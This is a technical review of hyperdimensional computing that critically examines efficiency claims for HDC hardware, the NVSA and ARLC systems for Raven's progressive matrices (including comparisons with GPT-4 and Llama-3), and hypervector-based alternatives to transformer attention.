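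Full parallelism also needs a large chip. *A Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifier for Inference on Tiny Devices*, by Duan, Xu and Ren, uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure. An earlier HDC accelerator that encoded all features at once used more than 100,000 of an FPGA's basic logic blocks. That is far too many for a tiny device, so Duan and colleagues process the features one after another with fewer than 1,000 blocks. On this design, an HDC classifier with 8,000 components takes half a millisecond to classify a handwritten digit. That is fast enough for most purposes, but a small device has to give up much of the parallelism.

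### What one pass buys

A single pass through the data produces a working classifier, but further passes that correct its mistakes make it more accurate. In tests by Duan and colleagues using vectors with 8,000 components, these passes raised accuracy from 85.9% to 90.7% on spoken letters and from 71.4% to 89.5% on fetal heart recordings.

Those further passes take a lot of memory or computation for a small device, which can either store the encoded training set or encode every recording again in each pass. For ISOLET, the encoded set takes 7.8 MB at 10,000 binary components per recording, twice as much as the raw measurements would take at one byte each.

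*LeHDC* trains better prototypes with methods from binary neural networks and leaves the encoder and the classification step unchanged, so the more accurate model takes no more time, memory or energy to run. Training can use more computation than the device could handle, since a large computer can train the prototypes once and send them to the device. Single-pass training is most useful when the device itself has to learn, for example when a user teaches it a new gesture.

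### Computing inside the memory

Moving stored hypervectors from memory to a processor can take more energy than the arithmetic. Hardware that computes in memory, such as the crossbars in IBM's HDC system, avoids most of this movement.

A crossbar stores one number at each crossing of a row and a column, as the electrical conductance of a small device. To compare an input with the prototypes, the chip applies a voltage to each row, set by the matching component of the input's hypervector. The current through each device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add up, so the column's total current is the dot product of the input with the prototype stored there. All 26 columns produce their totals in the same step, and converters turn them into digital numbers.

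The 2020 IBM system used 760,000 phase-change memory devices, which store a value by how far a speck of material has crystallised. It was about as accurate on this hardware as in software. It performed both encoding and comparison in memory, which matters because encoding accounts for most of the computation.

A post about the prototype, *Fulfilling Brain-inspired Hyperdimensional Computing with In-memory Computing*, claims "over 600% energy savings" compared with the most optimised digital systems. Savings can't exceed 100%, so this presumably means that the digital system used more than six times as much energy. The energy figure was partly estimated from circuit simulations. The digital circuit used for comparison ran the same HDC algorithm, so the result supports the case for in-memory hardware but doesn't show that HDC uses less energy than other kinds of classifier.

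Error tolerance makes such noisy devices usable, but it doesn't extend to systematic distortions like those that Chung and colleagues simulated.

### More bits and fewer components

Most HDC designs built for efficiency use binary components because they are the simplest. Angioli, Kymn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* that this choice ends up using more resources than it saves. They revive a 2014 design in which each component is one of a fixed number of positions around a circle. With 16 positions, a component takes four bits.

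Binding adds the positions and unbinding subtracts them. The chip needs no extra step to wrap around. For example, 14 + 5 = 19 doesn't fit in four bits, so the chip keeps only the lowest four bits, which represent 3, the correct position. Similarity depends on the distance between two positions, measured the shorter way around the circle. Bundling is harder because the chip has to look up the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each position, add them separately, and pick the position whose direction is closest to that of the sum.

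Angioli and colleagues tested the design on 123 datasets. With 1,024 components, it was on average 4.8 percentage points more accurate than binary spatter codes of the same length and 1.6 points less accurate than a version with 32 bits per component. With only 64 components, its accuracy averaged 75.5%, slightly above the 74.4% of binary vectors with 1,024 components. At those sizes, each prototype takes 256 bits in the design and 1,024 bits in the binary version.

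They also designed an FPGA accelerator and compared it with an existing one for binary vectors. At these lengths, the new design was 3.08 times faster on average and used 2.68 times less energy. The paper's conclusion gives 2.7 and 3.9, but its detailed results match the first pair. The times and energies come from detailed circuit simulations.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. On ISOLET, the smallest version of the new accelerator was 6.3 times faster than the smallest binary one, while the largest version was only 1.5 times faster and used almost as much energy. The new circuits are also larger than the binary ones when both accelerators process the same number of bits at a time. In the most convincing comparison, a small version of the new design was still 1.9 to 3.2 times faster than a somewhat larger binary one, depending on the dataset.

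This comparison is fairer than most because it uses similar hardware and roughly equal accuracy. But both systems use HDC, so it only shows which kind of hypervector needs fewer resources, not how HDC compares with other methods.

### Letting a compiler cut corners

If HDC tolerates errors, software should be able to save time by introducing some on purpose. *Compiler-Driven Approximation Tuning for Hyperdimensional Computing* (Routh, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ApproxHDC, a tool that looks for such shortcuts automatically. It can shorten the hypervectors, reduce the number of training passes, use smaller number formats, or skip some components when computing similarity. The user sets the acceptable loss of quality, and the tool tries many combinations and keeps the fastest one within that limit.

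On ISOLET, with a permitted accuracy loss of five percentage points, the tool made training and classification about 12 times faster on an ordinary processor and 13 times faster on a graphics processor. It did so by cutting the hypervectors from 2,048 to 256 components and the training passes from 10 to 3, and accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. For a clustering task, the tool kept all 1,024 components and made the task 17 times faster, mainly by using a simpler similarity measure and 3 passes instead of 20.

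These gains come more from the inefficient starting point than from error tolerance. The untuned program used 2,048 components and ten passes, which was more than the permitted accuracy required, and much of the speed-up comes from cutting that excess. Skipping components did help with another ISOLET classifier. Its best configuration used about 44% of the components in training comparisons and 82% in classification, and ran 24.65 times faster with a 4.8% loss of accuracy. An older tuning tool, which can't skip components in this way, achieved a 7-fold speed-up.

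Encoding usually tolerated approximation less than the other stages did. Routh and colleagues had to protect it from approximation in nearly all their applications, because encoding errors produce poorly defined prototypes. Unfortunately, encoding also accounts for most of the work in the ISOLET count.

In a simulated phase-change accelerator, tolerating more hardware noise reduced energy use by an estimated factor of about 1.5 but hardly affected speed. The tool made the accelerator 4.69 times faster, mostly by cutting training from 10 passes to 2, and the shorter run reduced energy use by the same factor. Converting currents to numbers more coarsely, which adds noise, raised the total energy reduction to as much as a factor of 7.12, with a further accuracy loss of about half a point.

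### What the savings are measured against

Cumbo and Chicco illustrate HDC's efficiency with an FPGA accelerator that was much faster and used much less energy than conventional processors. Specialised chips outperform general processors at almost any fixed task, so a comparison across different hardware can't show how much of the gain comes from the algorithm.

The largest ratios come from comparisons with graphics processors. Chung and colleagues list three HDC accelerators that use ferroelectric transistors, another device that can both store and compute:

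| Accelerator | Graphics processor | Speed-up | Gain in energy efficiency | Implied power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelHD | NVIDIA 1080 Ti | 33 | 59,287 | 1,800 |
| FeReX | NVIDIA 3090 Ti | 250 | 18,000 | 72 |
| MIMHD | NVIDIA 1080 | 56 | 314 | 5.6 |

Energy is power multiplied by time, so dividing the energy gain by the speed-up gives the ratio of the two devices' power draw, assuming both figures describe the same task. Almost all of RelHD's 59,287-fold energy gain comes from comparing a very low-power chip with a graphics card that can draw a few hundred watts. The card was built for large batches of heavy computation and is impractical for a wearable device such as a wristband.

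Comparing an accelerator with software on a small processor can also mislead. The processor that Angioli and colleagues used took 189 milliseconds to classify one ISOLET recording using 1,024 four-bit components. Adding their accelerator cut this to between 0.3 and 1.6 milliseconds, depending on the accelerator's size, and the largest version was 628 times faster than the processor alone. If a small processor running at 100 MHz needs ten clock cycles for each multiply-add, which is a guess, the linear classifier would take 1.6 milliseconds without any accelerator, matching the slowest accelerated time.

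A binary neural network is the natural comparison for a binary HDC classifier, which is equivalent to one layer of such a network. Duan and colleagues compare the two on handwritten digits. A three-layer binary network called FINN reached 95.8% accuracy with a 600 kB model, taking 240 microseconds and 96 microjoules per image. HDC with 8,000 components reached 87.4% with a 1,050 kB model, taking 499 microseconds and 37 microjoules. HDC used less energy but was slower, larger and much less accurate. The times and energies are only roughly comparable, because the two ran on different FPGAs and FINN used almost seven times as many logic blocks. A test at equal accuracy on the same chip would be more informative, and it should include an 8-bit linear support vector machine.

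### Vectors of 64 components

The low-dimensional classifier that Duan and colleagues propose has the same structure as HDC but uses shorter vectors. It binds feature vectors to value vectors, adds them up, takes signs and compares the result with one vector per class. It learns the feature, value and class vectors in training, so none of them is random.

For ISOLET, each of the 256 possible values has a 4-bit vector, and each feature has a 128-bit vector. The program repeats the value vector 32 times to match the feature vector's length, then binds the two as usual. During training, a small neural network produces the value vectors, and the feature and class vectors are the weights of a binary network. Backpropagation trains both networks together. Afterwards, the program stores the vectors and deletes the small network.

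| Dataset | HDC with corrections, 8,000 components | Trained vectors | Their length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87.4% | 92.7% | 64 |
| Pictures of clothing | 79.2% | 85.5% | 64 |
| Spoken letters | 90.7% | 91.3% | 128 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 89.5% | 90.5% | 64 |

The digit model takes up 6.48 kB, needs 4 microseconds per image and uses 64 nanojoules. Each figure is less than a hundredth of that for HDC on the same FPGA. In the operation count for spoken letters, the trained vectors need about 82,000 one-bit products and 10 kB of memory. Because the vectors are so short, these simple operations add up to only a twelfth of the work of the 8-bit linear classifier, and the vectors also take less memory.

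*Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing* also questions the need for long vectors and reports about 91% accuracy on handwritten digits with 64 components. Dejonghe and Leroux's trained codebook was more accurate at the same length. *MetaLDC* (2023) describes the required length as "a few to tens".

In classification, high dimension is largely a substitute for training. Random vectors have to be long so that they don't resemble each other by accident, but trained vectors can be shorter because they only have to separate the classes. The short trained vectors also tolerate random bit errors about as well as the long ones. A designer could even combine several short classifiers by majority vote and still use far less memory than one HDC model.

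Long vectors are still necessary for the uses Plate and Gayler had in mind, such as reading individual facts back from a record. The crosstalk formula for random vectors implies that the 617 bound pairs in a 128-bit vector would be unreadable.

HDC also loses its easy learning when it uses short trained vectors. To add a 27th class, an ordinary HDC program bundles a few examples into a new prototype without changing anything else. The low-dimensional classifier's feature vectors were trained on the original classes and may not separate a new one. Duan and colleagues trained theirs on a data-centre graphics processor, so the device saves energy partly because a much larger machine did the training. *MetaLDC* addresses this weakness with meta-learning, which trains a model in advance so that it can adapt quickly to new tasks on the device.

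## Visual reasoning with a neural network and hypervector algebra

The neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA), the IBM system that Rahimi demonstrated, solves puzzles about how several objects relate to each other. These puzzles need more of the hypervector algebra than classification does. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) describe NVSA in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*.

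### Raven's progressive matrices

A Raven's progressive matrix is a 3-by-3 grid of pictures with the last one missing. The test-taker picks the missing picture from a set of candidates. *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which numbers stand for colours. The first row is 9, 0, 9, the second is 6, 3, 9, and the third is 3, 2 and a blank. In both complete rows the first two numbers add up to the third, so the missing colour is 5. Shape and size follow their own rules, and only one candidate fits all the rules.

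Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and it requires no language. It suits a hybrid system because it requires both perception and reasoning. Programs can also generate the puzzles in bulk. The RAVEN dataset has 70,000 of them in seven layouts, which range from one object in the centre to a grid of up to nine. The objects come in five shapes, six sizes and ten shades of grey, and their number and position can vary too. Each attribute follows one of four rules:

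- Constant: the value stays the same along a row.
- Progression: it rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step.
- Arithmetic: the third value is the sum or difference of the first two.
- Distribute three: the same three values appear in every row, in a different order.

In RAVEN, each wrong candidate differs from the right answer in a single attribute, so a program can find the answer without using the puzzle itself, by taking the most common value of each attribute among the eight candidates. A revised version, I-RAVEN, corrects this flaw in the candidates.

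### From a picture to probabilities

The designer draws a random vector of 512 components, each +1 or −1, for every shape, size, colour and position. There are 22 positions across the seven layouts, so this takes 43 vectors. Binding one of each kind describes an object:

POSITION × SHAPE × SIZE × COLOUR

The program stores all 6,600 possible products in a fixed dictionary. A picture with several objects corresponds to the bundle of their vectors.

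ResNet-18, a standard neural network for image recognition, turns each picture into 512 numbers between −1 and +1. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles the bundle for the objects in the picture. A length of 512 is enough because the plain sum of nine object vectors has a cosine of 1/3 with each of them, while the best accidental match among 6,600 random vectors would be about 0.17.

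The program then compares the network's output with every dictionary entry. To estimate how likely the object in a given position is to be a triangle, it adds up the positive similarities of the 60 entries for triangles there, one for each combination of size and colour. It does the same for the other shapes and converts the totals into probabilities. From these it calculates five distributions for the whole picture, one each for shape, size, colour, number and position. The position distribution covers every arrangement of occupied places, and a 3-by-3 grid has 511 of them.

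### The addition rule in hypervector form

For the reasoning stage, the program switches to sparse vectors of 1,024 components. Each vector has four blocks of 256 positions, with a single 1 in each block. Binding, written ∘ here, adds the positions of the 1s in matching blocks and wraps around after 256.

To represent numbers, the program draws one random vector *e* and binds together as many copies of it as the number requires, so 3 becomes e³ = e ∘ e ∘ e. Suppose the 1s in *e* are at positions 17, 201, 90 and 5. Then the positions are

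- e³: 51, 91, 14, 15
- e²: 34, 146, 180, 10
- e³ ∘ e²: 85, 237, 194, 25

The last line is also e⁵, so binding two of these vectors adds the numbers they represent.

To test the addition rule on the colour puzzle, the program binds the first two vectors in each complete row and compares the result with the third. The first row gives e⁹ ∘ e⁰ = e⁹ and the second gives e⁶ ∘ e³ = e⁹, so both similarities are 1. The program multiplies these similarities by a check that the sum in the last row is a valid colour, which gives the rule a score of 1. The constant rule scores about 0 because e⁹ and e⁰ don't match, and the progression rule scores about 0 because the steps are too large. The program picks the rule with the highest score and applies it to the last row. Since e³ ∘ e² = e⁵, clean-up returns 5.

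If the network were always certain, ordinary integers would do the same job. Hypervectors become useful when it isn't. Suppose it gives a probability of 80% that the first colour in the last row is 3 and 20% that it is 4. The program represents this as a weighted bundle, and

(0.8 e³ + 0.2 e⁴) ∘ e² = 0.8 e⁵ + 0.2 e⁶

One binding deals with both possibilities, and it would take no longer with 511 of them.

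For the distribute-three rule, the program binds the three vectors in each row and checks whether two rows give the same product. The order of the vectors doesn't affect the product. The program uses unrelated random vectors for this rule because, with powers of *e*, the first two rows of the colour puzzle would both give e¹⁸ and appear to contain the same three values.

The program predicts every attribute of the missing picture, compares its predictions with the distributions for each candidate, and chooses the closest candidate. It works out the rules without using the candidates, so it can't exploit the flaw in RAVEN.

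### Accuracy and speed

Hersche and colleagues compare NVSA with neural networks and with PrAE, an earlier hybrid that connects a neural network to a symbolic search through the possible rules. The figures for CoPINet and DCNet come from earlier papers.

| System | Type | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | Network and symbolic search | 60.3% | 71.1% |
| SCL | Neural network | 87.2% | 84.3% |
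| CoPINet | Neural network | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| DCNet | Neural network | 93.6% | 49.4% |
| NVSA | Network and hypervectors | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| NVSA, trained on attribute labels | Network and hypervectors | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| People | | 84.4% | Not given |

Quanta Magazine reported that the system was nearly 88% accurate and that solutions using only neural networks were below 61%. The first figure is right, but the second is wrong, because SCL uses only a neural network and came within half a percentage point of NVSA on RAVEN and within four points on I-RAVEN. The magazine's figure may refer to SRAN, whose 60.8% on I-RAVEN was the best neural network result that the paper took from earlier work. The IBM group retrained two other networks itself, and both scored higher.

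NVSA's remaining errors come mostly from perception. For the main NVSA result in the table, training used the correct answers and rules but not the objects' attributes. That version solved only 54.3% of the I-RAVEN puzzles with a 3-by-3 layout. When the network first learned from labelled attributes, accuracy rose to 97.1% with the same reasoning stage.

NVSA averaged 68.3% on PGM, a different collection of matrix puzzles. This matched the IBM group's result after retraining a neural network called MRNet, but MRNet's developers had reported 93.4%.

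The magazine's figure of "almost 250 times faster" comes from one row of the paper's timing results, which show how many minutes an ordinary processor took to solve 2,000 puzzles when given the correct attributes.

| Layout | PrAE, restricted search | PrAE, full search | NVSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 grid | 1.0 | 1.1 | 12.6 |
| 3-by-3 grid | 648.1 | 15,408.5 | 63.2 |
| 2-by-2 grid inside a larger object | 1.4 | 2.2 | 18.5 |

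In the 3-by-3 grid, NVSA is 244 times faster than the full search at similar accuracy (96.9% against 97.5%). It is about ten times faster than the original PrAE, which skips some possibilities and reaches 94.2% accuracy. In the two smaller layouts, NVSA is 8 to 13 times slower than PrAE.

This difference comes from the number of possibilities a symbolic program has to check one by one. With 511 arrangements per picture, the distribute-three rule for position has about 265 million versions. A 2-by-2 grid has 15 arrangements and 5,460 versions, which a processor can check faster than it can process long vectors.

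### What the designers supplied

In NVSA, only the neural network learns. The designers supplied the list of attributes and their values, the four rules and their formulas, and the choice between related and unrelated vectors. For two of the rules on position, they calculated directly with the probabilities instead of using hypervectors. They also trained a separate network for each layout.

NVSA applies the same formulas to every attribute, which helps it with unfamiliar puzzles. In one experiment, the researchers removed all training puzzles that combined a certain rule with a certain attribute, such as a constant shape, and tested the system only on puzzles with that combination. NVSA solved between 78% and 100% of them, depending on the combination, while two neural networks solved less than 40%. However, NVSA already had the formula for the missing combination, so it needed to generalise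 much less than the neural networks.

New objects were a bigger problem. In another experiment, every training object had either a colour from one chosen set or a shape from another, and the test objects had neither. The network identified none of the test objects correctly, and it also scored 0% for the other five pairs of attributes. It failed because the encoding uses binding, which destroys similarity. The vector for a red triangle is unrelated to the vectors for a red square and a blue triangle, so learning those two doesn't help the network identify the first. An encoding that instead bound each value to a role and bundled the results raised the score to 72% for colour and shape, but two of the six attribute pairs remained at 0%.

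The team also tested the network on analogies. For example, if picture A shows a small square and picture B a large pentagon in the same place, the program has to work out what should follow a small square somewhere else. It multiplies the network's outputs for the three pictures, as for the dollar of Mexico, and it solved every puzzle of this type. But the multiplication only swaps one value for another. If the third picture showed a triangle, the product would contain TRIANGLE × SQUARE × PENTAGON, which matches nothing in the dictionary. This problem did not arise in the puzzles because the third object could differ from the first only in attributes that stayed constant between A and B.

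### Learning the rules

Later systems learn the formulas from examples. Learn-VRF, which Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, starts from the observation that the formulas share one form:

(c₁ ∘ c₂ ∘ c₃) ⊘ (c₄ ∘ c₅ ∘ c₆)

Here ⊘ is unbinding, which subtracts numbers. Each of the six slots can hold the vector of any known picture or e⁰, which changes nothing. Training finds the weights that determine what goes into each slot. The resulting formulas are readable. In numbers, one of them amounts to

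missing value = first in row 3 + first in row 1 − second in row 1

Training found one formula that works for two rules. If the values are constant along each row, the last two terms cancel and the formula repeats the first value of row 3. If three values shift one place to the right from row to row, the formula also gives the correct answer.

Learn-VRF receives the correct attributes instead of pictures. It averages 84.1% accuracy on I-RAVEN and is almost perfect in layouts where position doesn't vary. In the 3-by-3 grid, its accuracy drops to 50.9% because the rules for position use logic that its formulas can't express.

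Its successor, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness (ARLC), has twelve slots and uses the same formulas for every row. Camposampiero and colleagues use the colour puzzle to show why more slots help. Learn-VRF represents all values as powers of *e*, and both complete rows add up to 18, so it can confuse addition with distribute three. The formulas for both rules predict the first two rows perfectly but disagree on the third, where one gives 5 and the other 13. The extra slots let a formula include terms that check whether its rule applies. A designer can also program the rules into ARLC and then train it further, which slightly improves its accuracy.

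The designers still choose the attributes, put their values in numerical order and restrict the formulas to addition and subtraction, all choices that suit these puzzles. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, argue that Learn-VRF and ARLC can't handle every rule because they represent attributes too narrowly. Their system, Rel-SAR, works from pictures and includes vectors for true and false. It has one general formula for numerical rules and another for logical ones, so it can handle rules about which places are occupied.

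### Comparisons with language models

*Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero et al., 2024) compared ARLC with two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, on 500 I-RAVEN puzzles with one object per picture. All three received the correct attributes rather than the pictures, ARLC as hypervectors and the language models as rows of numbers in text.

GPT-4's score depended heavily on the prompt. It solved 56.0% of the puzzles when asked to choose among the eight candidates with all attributes in one prompt. When it predicted each missing value separately and a program then picked the closest candidate, it solved 91.4%. A majority vote over seven attempts raised this to 93.2%.

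The team also created longer puzzles, called I-RAVEN-X, with ten pictures per row and values up to 999. This table gives the share of whole puzzles solved and the accuracy on attributes that follow the arithmetic rule.

| Model | I-RAVEN, puzzles | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X, puzzles | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
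| ARLC, learned rules | 98.4% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| ARLC, programmed rules | 97.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The language models did well on the other three rules in I-RAVEN, so arithmetic was their main weakness. Nearly half of GPT-4's errors fit a rule inferable from the last row or two alone. In one puzzle, the rows are (8, 2, 6), (1, 0, 1) and (8, 7, blank). The answer is 1 because each row's third number is the first minus the second, but someone who looked only at the last row might continue the countdown with 6.

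The comparison favours ARLC in two ways. ARLC was trained on this type of puzzle and its rules have a built-in form that suits these puzzles, whereas the language models are general-purpose. GPT-4's prompt also told it to "only return the missing numbers", so it could not write out its working. This is a serious handicap when adding up nine numbers, even though the team had found that the instruction slightly improved GPT-4's accuracy. The instruction reduced Llama-3's accuracy, so the team gave that model a different prompt. The team did not test OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering, because only a preview was available and another study had found that it solved 18% of RAVEN puzzles.

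ARLC's best results on the long puzzles come from rules that people programmed. When the attributes are correct, there is no uncertainty to represent, so a few lines of ordinary code could add the numbers just as well. The vectors also make some numbers indistinguishable. With blocks of 256 positions, the code for a number repeats every 256, so 5 and 261 get the same vector. The paper doesn't mention longer blocks for the larger values, so its programmed rules may have succeeded partly because such pairs rarely appeared among the candidates.

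SCL, a specialised neural network, also does better than ARLC on the ordinary one-object puzzles. It solves 99.9% of them from the pictures.

### Analogy since 2023

The Quanta Magazine article said that the opacity of neural networks makes it "almost impossible" to get them to reason by analogy. Some research from that year supported this. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested several models and concluded that they had trouble recognising new abstract patterns, and that the usual prompting techniques didn't help.

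But there was already evidence against it. SCL had come close to NVSA, and GPT-3 averaged 86.5% on I-RAVEN when given the attributes as text. That average may overstate GPT-3's ability to use analogies, because language models can do well on the grid layouts using only the last row.

The claim is no longer tenable. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model that works through a problem before answering, scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1, a different test of abstract visual puzzles. This shows that a neural network can solve such puzzles, though not how o3 would do on I-RAVEN-X. GPT-4's results on I-RAVEN-X are therefore poor evidence about current models.

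The hybrid has other advantages that hold even when neural networks succeed. ARLC has only 480 weights (five formulas with twelve slots each and eight weights per slot), compared with 70 billion in Llama-3. People can read its formulas and predict what they will do with new numbers, whereas a language model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. NVSA can also weigh a very large number of uncertain possibilities at once, which is the advantage that depends most directly on hypervectors.

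All of this requires a person to list the relevant attributes first, which is easy for grey shapes on a white background. The network that recognises them is still opaque, but its named outputs make some errors easier to trace. Hersche and colleagues found a fault in RAVEN this way. In one layout, some squares with different recorded sizes looked identical because the image resolution was too low. This problem affected 42% of the pictures.

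## Hypervectors in large image models and language models

ARLC's input already lists the attributes of every object. For photographs and ordinary text, another system must first produce that description, and large neural networks are by far the best at this. HDC could replace such a network, replace one of its parts, or help people interpret it. The evidence for replacing whole networks comes from small images and sensor data. HDC has successfully replaced parts of image networks and small transformers. Its use for interpretation has reached the largest models, including a language model with 109 billion parameters.

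### Replacing the network

HDC on its own performs poorly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Dejonghe and Leroux's trained codebook reached about 48.5% accuracy, while convolutional networks passed 90% more than a decade ago. An encoder that binds each pixel to a fixed position would probably do far worse on ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

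The gap is also wide for recordings from several sensors at once. *BiHDTrans* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on seven such datasets, including spoken digits, heartbeats and road traffic. Plain HDC averaged 33.1%, compared with 86.2% for a small conventional transformer.

The encoder explains much of that gap. Plain HDC turns each time step into a hypervector, permutes it to mark its position, and multiplies all the steps together. If two recordings of the same digit have 93 steps each, and matching steps have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the products have a similarity of 0.9⁹³, or about 0.00005, so the recordings look unrelated. Plain HDC scored 10.2% on ten spoken digits, which is no better than guessing. DistHD, an HDC method that adjusts its encoder during training, reached 95.1% on the same digits and 69.9% on average. That average is a fairer measure of HDC without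 attention, and it is still 16 points below the transformer's.

### Replacing the output layer

The last layer of an image classifier compares the network's output vector with one learned vector per class. For 1,000 classes and 512 components per vector, this layer needs 512,000 weights. Hersche's group at IBM has tried a factorised output layer on ImageNet, which represents each class as a product of codebook vectors instead. Two codebooks of 32 fixed vectors each give 1,024 products, enough for every class, so the program stores 64 vectors, or 32,768 numbers. The network learns to output a vector close to the right product, and a search like the resonator's finds the factors.

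This removes most of the output layer's weights, but that layer holds only about 4% of ResNet-18's nearly 12 million weights. The convolutional layers still do all the image recognition. The factors have no meaning unless the designer assigns related classes to the same codebook entry.

### Attention with holographic binding

Attention is a more ambitious target, because it is the central operation of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. From this vector an attention layer computes three more: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *t*, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, a step called softmax. It then adds up the values with those weights:

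outputₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ

With T tokens there are T² weights, so 10,000 tokens need 100 million.

Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, wanted to detect malware from the raw bytes of a program, which can run to millions. Their layer avoids the T² comparisons. Writing ⊛ for circular convolution, it works as follows:

1. Bind each key to its value and add up the results: β = Σᵢ kᵢ ⊛ vᵢ.
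2. Unbind each token's query from this one vector: v̂ₜ = qₜ⁻¹ ⊛ β.
3. Compute the cosine between the result and the token's own value: aₜ = cos(vₜ, v̂ₜ).
4. Apply softmax to all T cosines, and output each value multiplied by its weight: outputₜ = wₜ vₜ.

Computation now grows in proportion to T. Steps 1 and 2 are the familiar record and query, but the record holds far too many pairs for its size. In the malware tests, each token's vector had 256 components divided among eight parallel attention heads, or 32 per head. At the greatest length, each head sums 131,072 pairs into those 32 components. The crosstalk formula for random vectors then gives the right value a lead of about 0.01 standard deviations.

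Alam and colleagues found that using v̂ₜ directly reduced the model to random guessing. Steps 3 and 4 avoid this by returning to the original values. They argue that softmax also removes the noise, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. But this cancels only noise that all tokens share, and crosstalk generally differs from one token to the next.

The result is also a much weaker operation than ordinary attention, which can copy content from one token to another. The holographic layer only rescales each token's own value, so the rest of the sequence influences that token through a single number per head. The layer can't concentrate its weight on one token either. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another, and in a sequence of 1,000 tokens no token can receive more than 0.73% of the total. Adding a scaling factor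 that allows sharper weights made no meaningful difference to the results, which suggests that the trained model didn't rely on precise retrieval.

It performed well all the same. The Long Range Arena is a set of classification tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. These are some of the results, with the average taken over five tasks:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Film reviews | Document matching | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | Average |
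|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 36.4% | 64.3% | 57.5% | 42.4% | 54.4% |
| Luna-256 | 38.0% | 65.8% | 79.6% | 47.9% | 62.0% |
| H-Transformer-1D | 49.5% | 78.7% | 64.0% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Holographic, one layer | 38.8% | 66.5% | 75.4% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| Holographic, several layers | 40.0% | 65.4% | 76.2% | 50.5% | 60.8% |

The holographic model needed 20 passes through the data, while the others had 200. The claimed training speedup of up to 280 times is this factor of ten multiplied by a 28-fold advantage over Luna-256 in examples per second. The 28-fold figure compares one holographic layer with six Luna layers. When both models have several layers, the speed advantage is tenfold. The comparison also omits state-space models, a rival design for long sequences that the paper calls highly promising.

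On malware, the holographic model reached 91.0% accuracy with 16,384 bytes per file and could train on up to 131,072 bytes. The ordinary transformer ran out of memory at around 8,000 bytes. A simpler model that mixes tokens with a Fourier transform was slightly faster than the holographic model but 4.5 points less accurate.

These tasks all require one label per input, which suits a layer that rescales tokens before the model averages them. A language model has to predict each next token from the earlier ones, which the layer can't do as it stands because β already contains the later tokens. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) applies a different method to language modelling. Its binding operation lies between complex-valued binding and the full tensor product, and can take account of order. The paper replaces a transformer's attention with a mechanism based on this operation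 and reports better results than with an ordinary transformer. This one experiment is encouraging, but methods that help small language models often stop helping in large ones.

### A binary transformer for sensors

BiHDTrans keeps more of ordinary attention but gives up numerical precision. It encodes and permutes each time step as plain HDC does, but keeps the steps separate instead of multiplying them together. It then binds each step's hypervector to three trained vectors of +1s and −1s, one each to make the queries, keys and values. An ordinary transformer uses a full matrix in place of each vector, which for 10,000 components would need 100 million weights instead of 10,000.

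The attention scores are also binary. The layer includes a time step only if the dot product of the query and key is positive. The output is the majority vote of the included values. One further binding leads to class prototypes, which Zhang and colleagues train together with the binding vectors by backpropagation.

| Classifier | Average accuracy on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| Conventional transformer, one block | 86.2% |
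| BiHDTrans | 84.4% |
| Best binary transformer (BiT) | 77.7% |
| Best earlier HDC method (DistHD) | 69.9% |
| LeHDC | 43.6% |

LeHDC uses the same kind of trained prototypes but multiplies the time steps together, so most of the 41-point difference between it and BiHDTrans comes from attention. The binary transformers were trained without the special methods their designers recommend, which may have lowered their accuracy.

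BiHDTrans takes up about 12 kB on average. On an FPGA, it was 39 times faster than the binary transformers when the speedups on the seven datasets are averaged, or 28 times faster when average times are compared. These results are useful for a wearable device, but the model has a single attention block, and the paper leaves natural language and larger transformers to future work.

### Do transformers already bind?

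Transformers may already learn binding during training, in which case nobody needs to add it. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) applied the framework to an early language model. *Attention as Binding* (2025), a review, argues that attention is a soft, approximate form of hypervector algebra in which queries and keys act as roles, values as fillers, and the attention weights perform the unbinding.

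There is an exact version of this for a simplified attention layer without softmax. If the layer binds each value to its key with a tensor product and adds up the results, multiplying by a query gives

(Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

The left side is Smolensky's unbinding, and the right side is attention with plain dot products as weights. Applying softmax to those weights breaks the equality. Ordinary attention also stores every key and value separately and uses all of them, rather than compressing the sequence into one vector of fixed length. This avoids the crosstalk that limits a hypervector, but the memory required grows with the text. Calling attention "binding" is reasonable as an analogy, but the capacity formulas for hypervectors don't apply to it.

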